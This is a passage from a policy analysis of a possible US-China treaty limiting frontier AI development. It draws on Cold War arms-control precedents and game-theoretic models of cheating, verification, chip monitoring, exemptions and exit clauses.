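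The United States gained a great deal at first, roughly doubling its strategic warheads in the early 1970s without adding missiles. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and was deploying it by the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. It had 308 launchers for the largest type. If each of those missiles carried ten warheads, it could aim 3,080 warheads at the 1,054 American silos, nearly three at each.

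The new warheads also made a first strike more attractive to both sides. If an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo, it uses up two single-warhead missiles for every missile it destroys, but one missile carrying ten warheads can destroy five. American officials spent years looking for a way to base a new missile so that it could survive such an attack, but eventually put fifty of them in existing silos. Henry Kissinger, who had advised President Nixon during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

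The United States did not break a promise in this case, so the case is not direct evidence about compliance. It does show a government valuing a lead as though the lead would last. The earlier calculations would have contained the same error if they had counted only the first five years. A later treaty, START II, would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. The two countries signed it in 1993 but never put it into practice, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

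### The withdrawals from the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. A party can leave by giving six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

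The Polish and Baltic defence ministers said in March 2025 that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to use new means of defence. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pointed out that Russia had never joined the convention and was using mines. The war in Ukraine had made mines look more valuable, since Russian minefields did much to stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023.

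The five governments appear to have left the convention out of fear of Russia. A minefield inside Finland does not threaten Russia much, so this is close to the situation in which Jervis thought states could protect themselves without alarming others. Other parties and humanitarian organisations criticised the withdrawals but imposed no serious penalty. Norway also borders Russia and faced the same threat, but it stayed in the convention, so a rise in the military value of mines cannot be the whole explanation.

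The most worrying feature for an AI treaty is that the rival was outside the agreement. A cap between the United States and China could lose support in either country if a third state developed stronger models, even if both signatories complied. Russia could hardly do this soon. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) estimates that Russia is as much as four years behind the two leaders.

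### The treaty that held for thirty years

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The treaty was meant to keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation, so that neither would need to keep adding missiles to overcome the other's defences.

For most of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's life, cheating offered little military advantage. Interceptors worked badly, and an attacker could overwhelm them cheaply by adding warheads. The United States completed its permitted site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. A nationwide defence would also have needed huge radars that took years to build, which would have given the other side a long time to respond.

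The Soviet Union seriously violated the treaty once. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, at an inland site where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for six years, then admitted it in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States protested throughout but stayed in the treaty. It could safely wait because one radar could not threaten its ability to retaliate.

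By the late 1990s the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had become less attractive to the United States. Interceptors were improving, North Korea had launched a long-range rocket over Japan, and Russia was too poor to match an American programme. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, arguing that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or hostile smaller states. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as an answer to the American withdrawal.

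This history matches the calculations better than the other four do. The treaty lasted while the potential military advantage was small and a violation would take years to produce it. It ended when the potential advantage grew for one party and the other could no longer retaliate effectively. The history also illustrates the commitment problem, because nobody in 1972 could promise what a much stronger United States would do in 2001. But the new American defences were aimed at weaker states, so rivalry with Russia was only part of the reason the treaty ended.

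### Whether agreements require equal strength

Mahmood claims that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms was reached either when the parties were already at overall strategic parity or when the weaker one had decided that it could not win and would do better to lock in a disadvantage. He also claims that no agreement between unequal states over a critical technology has ever made the leader give up its overall advantage or constrained the other state's development.

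Mahmood names no source, and it is unclear who first made the claim. McGuire, a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, made a related argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argued that China will not accept effective limits on AI while it believes it can catch up, but he did not make the broader historical claim.

The main nuclear treaties support it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the SALT negotiations took place after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. China, with a much smaller arsenal, has refused to join such talks. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, published in the state-run Global Times, expresses the same suspicion about AI, warning that Washington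 could use the language of arms control to lock in existing technological gaps.

The test ban of 1963 is the best counterexample. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, which went on to reach parity, had not accepted second place. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only tests "in all environments" could achieve or maintain superiority, so they thought a ban would weaken the leader's position. However, Britain was also a party, and the treaty allowed underground tests, so both superpowers could continue their programmes. The treaty is therefore clearer evidence against the claim about parity than against the claim about giving up an advantage.

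Agreements among several states provide more exceptions. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain accepted equality with the United States in battleships after more than a century of naval supremacy. The United States scrapped a shipbuilding programme that could have put it ahead of every other navy. Japan accepted three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to each of them, but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricted nuclear development in most of the world while five states kept their weapons.

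A defender of the claim could answer that Britain could no longer afford to win, and that Japan and the non-nuclear states had accepted their positions. That answer makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because any weaker state that signs an unequal treaty has in some sense accepted its position. To test the claim, an analyst would need evidence from before the signing that the weaker state had given up hope of catching up. Parity also depends on what one counts. The 1972 accords allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, which had about twice as many warheads.

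The claim is still useful as a warning about the working example. An equal cap on compute would let China catch up with the United States, which the US may refuse to accept. A pause in research could preserve the American lead, but Salib argued that China would reject permanent second place.

McGuire would solve this by tightening export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have reason to negotiate, and he expects it would comply for fear of detection and reprisal. The past cases give him limited support, because a stronger state may be able to get a signature but not compliance. Japan accepted an unequal limit, but only while it suited Japan. The Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power when it ended the moratorium in 1961, and it was close to collapse in 1990 and 1991, when it rejected repeated American and British demands to close its biological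 programme.

### The limits of the comparison

In all four cases where a state cheated, resumed, refused a limit or withdrew, the weapon had become more valuable beforehand. This is limited evidence that decisiveness erodes restraint, since the cases were chosen largely because restraint failed. Suppose the weapon's value rose under 12 of 20 treaties, and the only four treaties that broke down were among those 12. Every breakdown would have followed a rise in value, but two-thirds of the treaties facing a rise would have survived. Nobody can estimate the real proportion from five cases.

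Successful restraint also attracts less attention, because historians have less to explain when a government considers cheating and decides against it, and the papers that would reveal such decisions often stay secret. In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. New START, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, worked fairly well for much of its life. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, judges it largely effective at managing the nuclear competition, although Russia suspended it in 2023 and it expired in February 2026.

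Cheating in the Cold War cases may also have endangered the victim less than cheating on an AI treaty would. For most of the period, both superpowers could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so neither stood to lose everything if the other cheated on a narrower agreement. Most of the weapons also took years to build. A state deceived about an AI model that was useful within weeks might not have the time the United States had in 1961 or 1983.

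There is no closer precedent in current diplomacy. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September do not limit either country's AI development and include no verification. They are confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, so if either government kept to them, that would be weak evidence that it would keep to a cap.

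None of the five cases involved a technology as useful to civilians as AI. Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control developed to count weapons, whereas the same AI model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. Their objection is weaker against a treaty that counts chips and training runs, but it still applies to what a state would give up by complying. Biological weapons come closest, because drug companies use similar laboratories and fermenters. But the convention left those companies free to make medicines, whereas a cap on frontier models would restrict commercial products directly. In the earlier example, adding economic gains to military ones cut the suspicion a state could tolerate from 60 to 20 per cent. Cases in which governments gave up almost no civilian benefit may therefore make an AI treaty look easier to keep than it would be.

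## Changing the treaty's terms so that compliance is safer

The drafters of an AI treaty can change the incentive to cheat through the terms they choose. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect them.

Gan's example of a three-year pause offers a rough way to compare terms. In the example, the pause stops being worthwhile at month 18.9 as chips accumulate. Gan calculated how that date changes with cheaper inspections and with matched safety research, and the other two results follow from the same model.

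| Added term | What it changes | When the agreement stops being worthwhile | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Month 18.9 | None |
| Compute doubles once a year instead of twice | The response window | After about three years | Fewer new chips for customers |
| Inspections cost half as much | The price of deterrence | Month 31.8 or later | Years of research, and more access for inspectors |
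| Both countries do the same safety research | The value of complying | Month 25.5 | Inspectors must check safety work too |
| The pause lasts two years instead of three | The time a cheat has to catch up | Not before the pause ends | Less time to make AI safer |

As before, the direction of each change deserves more trust than the date.

### Limits on compute growth

The working example does not limit total compute. Such a limit would slow the growth in the number of chips available to a secret programme. A complete freeze would stop that growth, so a programme begun in the third year would have no more chips than one begun on the first day. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judged that tracking chips through the supply chain would be enough to enforce a limit on total compute.

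Customers would bear much of the burden. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. A pause would free the capability research compute, so customers could have about twice as much even if the total stayed fixed. But at the growth rate Gan assumes, the extra compute would replace only about six months of new chips.

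The level of each country's ceiling is harder to settle. A freeze at today's levels would preserve any American advantage in chips. Equal ceilings would look fairer to China, but they would depend on cheap inspections. They would cut the follower's initial catch-up time to 4.4 months, which is too short for the treaty in Gan's example to begin. If inspections cost half as much, 3.45 months is enough. With equal ceilings and a freeze, the same equations give a catch-up time of about five months that does not shrink.

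### Cheaper monitoring and a faster response

Halving the cost of monitoring helps more than the date in the table suggests. After month 31.8, too little of the three-year pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost would prevent the agreement from starting at all.

Random testing is one way to keep costs down. Aarne and Petrie calculated that testing one in every 1,000 finished chips would give a 63 per cent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 tampered chips, and a chance above 99.99 per cent of exposing a batch of 10,000. The method works only for chips from inspected factories.

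Each extra month that a country needs to restart its programme shortens the agreement by about four months. The agreement lasts until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. A treaty could reduce the delay by letting each state keep a research team and some chips in reserve. A state could also use that reserve to cheat, so inspectors would need to keep the chips under seal.

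The deadline for detection also has to change over time. Suppose the treaty gives inspectors a year to find a violation because the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 needs only 8.6 months. If inspectors detect the cheating ten months after it starts, they have met their deadline, but the follower has already had enough time to catch up.

### Matched safety research

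Gan assumes that the follower normally learns about AI safety half as fast as the leader. This term would require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors would check that it did. In the model, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by 32 per cent. The same cut would lower the risk in the treaty game from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raise the value of mutual compliance from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating would then be slightly less tempting and each country would pay slightly more for inspectors, so the shortest workable response window would fall from 6.9 to 5.4 months.

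The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 per cent. The model also assumes that safety research never makes AI more capable. In practice, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army, and a state could disguise forbidden research as safety work.

### End dates, reviews and exits

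An end date limits how long a cheat has to catch up. On Gan's figures, a pause of up to about 25 months could hold to its end, because by the time inspections became too expensive, a new secret programme could not catch up before the pause ended. But a shorter pause is less safe. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is about 7 per cent with a two-year mutual pause and about 2 per cent with a three-year one.

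Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how such a treaty should end and found that none of the past treaties he surveyed set out conditions for ending it entirely. A fixed date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing. Progress in safety is a better measure but harder to agree on. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident.

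Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. His treaty caps training compute without pausing research, so Gan's dates do not apply to it directly. But five years is a long time to keep one standard of detection, which is a reason to hold reviews at least once a year.

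A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and he wanted the parties to have time to stay ahead if an outsider began building one. The START nuclear treaty required six months' notice and New START three. He would leave the clause out if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

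An exit clause mainly helps a state that fears being cheated, because it can leave openly instead of cheating first. A state that wants to win has little reason to leave openly. If its rival resumes the AI work the treaty had stopped as soon as it receives the notice, the departing state can expect a contested race, which ranks below mutual compliance in Gan's payoffs.

The treaty can also begin gradually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the full restrictions later. This could reduce suspicion before states have much at stake in the treaty. But it would also delay the restrictions, and laboratories may meanwhile train models that cannot be recalled under any later treaty.

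### Reporting violations or preventing them

Aarne and Petrie studied AI chips fitted with a tamper-resistant second processor. In one design, the chips provide proof of what they have computed, and states must respond to any violation themselves. In the other, the chips block forbidden work.

Aarne and Petrie argued that the second design could give a state that cheats successfully a larger lead. If a state secretly finds a way around the locks, its rival's chips stay locked even after the rival discovers the cheating, and unlocking them may take time. With chips that only report, the rival can drop the limits at once.

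In their model, mutual compliance is worth 1 and winning the race is worth W. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning, compliance is better as long as

W(1 − p)w < 1.

With W at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, a state should comply unless cheating would give it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection should keep that chance close to 50 per cent. However, the limit is sensitive to W, the value of winning, and falls to 56 per cent if W is 2.

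Without locks on the chips, however, both states could switch all of them to forbidden work the day the treaty collapsed. Locks would also be better if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible at present.

Their argument compares two ways of enforcing rules. It does not show that a treaty allowing development to continue is safer than a halt, though Gan's model gives some support for that claim. In the model, if the leader keeps working slowly, with just under 1 per cent of its compute on capability research instead of 50 per cent, a follower cheating at full speed comes close but never overtakes it. The same follower would overtake a halted leader within a year.

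Such a slow treaty would suit only unequal rivals, since a leader facing a rival with equal research capacity would have to work at full speed to stay ahead. It would also do little for safety if the follower cheated from the start, reducing the chance of catastrophe only from 80 per cent in an open race to 72 per cent.

### Exemptions for military use

The working example already lets armed forces use any permitted model. A broader exemption would also let them train models above the cap. This would reduce the incentive to break the treaty, because a government could give its military those models without cheating. It would also keep foreign inspectors out of secret sites. Some governments might refuse to sign without the exemption.

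In cyber operations, though, the exemption would permit the outcome the treaty is meant to prevent. In the earlier example of software flaws, both states could have 240 exposed flaws instead of 160 without breaking a rule. An exempt data centre could also hide other forbidden work. In Gan's calibration, an exemption for 2 per cent of the leader's compute could cover the follower's whole secret programme.

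A better exemption would let a state keep the purpose of a military training run secret, but not its size. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data centre could be cut off from outside networks and release only a short, verifiable statement of compliance. This would reduce the security risk of inspection, but it would require hardware that both countries' intelligence services trust. Software for small drones would fall below the cap anyway.

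Rules on how AI is used are easier to accept. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons as a starting point for cooperation. Such a rule takes away little that either military wants, so neither has much reason to break it, but it does not limit the models themselves.

### Sharing defensive cyber tools

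A state that wants a forbidden model only to protect its own computers might accept a shared one instead. Suppose the two governments jointly train a model that finds 40 per cent of flaws, and each uses it only to repair its own software. For everything else, they use permitted models, which find 20 per cent. Each state then has 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 120 exposed flaws. In the earlier example, a state could get no lower than this even if it was the only one cheating, so the shared model removes most of the defensive reason to cheat.

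A shared model is hard to limit to defensive use. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip runs the same computation to search for flaws whether the user means to fix them or exploit them. They describe an arrangement in which other states run a leading model privately on their own chips but cannot copy it or remove its safeguards. Privacy would make sharing more acceptable, but it would also let a state scan a rival's software and claim that the software was its own.

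A joint centre could avoid some of this by accepting only widely sold commercial software and sending every fix to the maker and both governments. This would help banks and hospitals, but neither military would submit its secret code, so both would keep part of their reason to want a better model.

### Whether to bargain from a longer lead

Washington must also decide how to get China to sign. McGuire's plan would first lengthen the American lead through export controls. The best argument for it is that a government that expects to catch up would give up that chance by accepting a freeze, whereas a treaty may be its best option once catching up looks hopeless. A longer lead would also give the United States more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, would make the agreement last until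 about month 24 instead of month 18.9.

But the restrictions would also change what each side expected from a race. If they raised the American share of control in a contested race from 50 to 55 per cent, China would gain less by complying, and the agreement would end at about month 16, sooner than with no restrictions. The United States might also become less interested in a treaty. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, with the value of winning set at 1.5, a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning prefers a treaty only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is above 17 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, that threshold rises to 26 per cent. They suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join.

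In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein argued instead that China will not accept permanent second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Trade restrictions, especially on chips, are the obvious means. This approach is attractive because it could make refusal worse for China while still offering it acceptable terms inside the treaty. Suppose the threat lowered the value to China of a contested race from 1.0 to 0.7, without hurting the United States, and also applied if inspectors caught China cheating. Under Gan's other assumptions, the agreement would last until about month 23.

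The threat works only if Beijing believes it, and recent American policy gives it reason to doubt. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that both countries escalated their restrictions in 2025 and then rolled them back, and that Washington held off on new controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and later approved sales of a more capable chip. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claims that China does not want the chips, in which case withholding them would be a weak threat. However, the restriction on remote access to chips in November 2026 suggests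 that Washington has not given up such measures.

The third view is that pressure would confirm Chinese fears. Its strongest support comes from RAND's coordination game. In that example, if new restrictions led Beijing to put the chance that Washington was secretly racing above 20 per cent, China would race too, even though it wanted the treaty to hold. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Townhall opinion column that favours using American leverage, describes a conversation in Beijing in which the writer mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination and a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that Chinese officials and state media have expressed in public.

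Pressure may help if China refuses the treaty because it expects to win or catch up, but is likely to backfire if China refuses because it fears a trap. Salib and Goldstein's approach could work in either case if Washington published the treaty terms first and promised to lift the restrictions once inspectors confirmed a specific step, such as a declaration of all large data centres. Without such a promise, Chinese officials would have trouble telling a bargaining threat from a plan to keep China behind.

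### Questions to ask of a draft treaty

1. Does the text limit each state's total stock of advanced chips, or only the size of its training runs?
2. Does any exemption allow a military or intelligence agency to train a model above the cap?
3. May inspectors check the size of training runs at military data centres?
4. How many months do inspectors have to find a violation, and does that deadline shorten on fixed dates?
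5. Have both states committed money for monitoring for the whole term?
6. May a state restart its own programme as soon as inspectors confirm a violation, and has it shown in an exercise how long that takes?
7. On what date must the parties renew, relax or end the limits?
8. Is the notice period for withdrawal at least as long as the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre?
9. Can both states get fixes for software flaws that only a model above the cap would find?
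10. Which verified step would end each trade restriction used to obtain the treaty?
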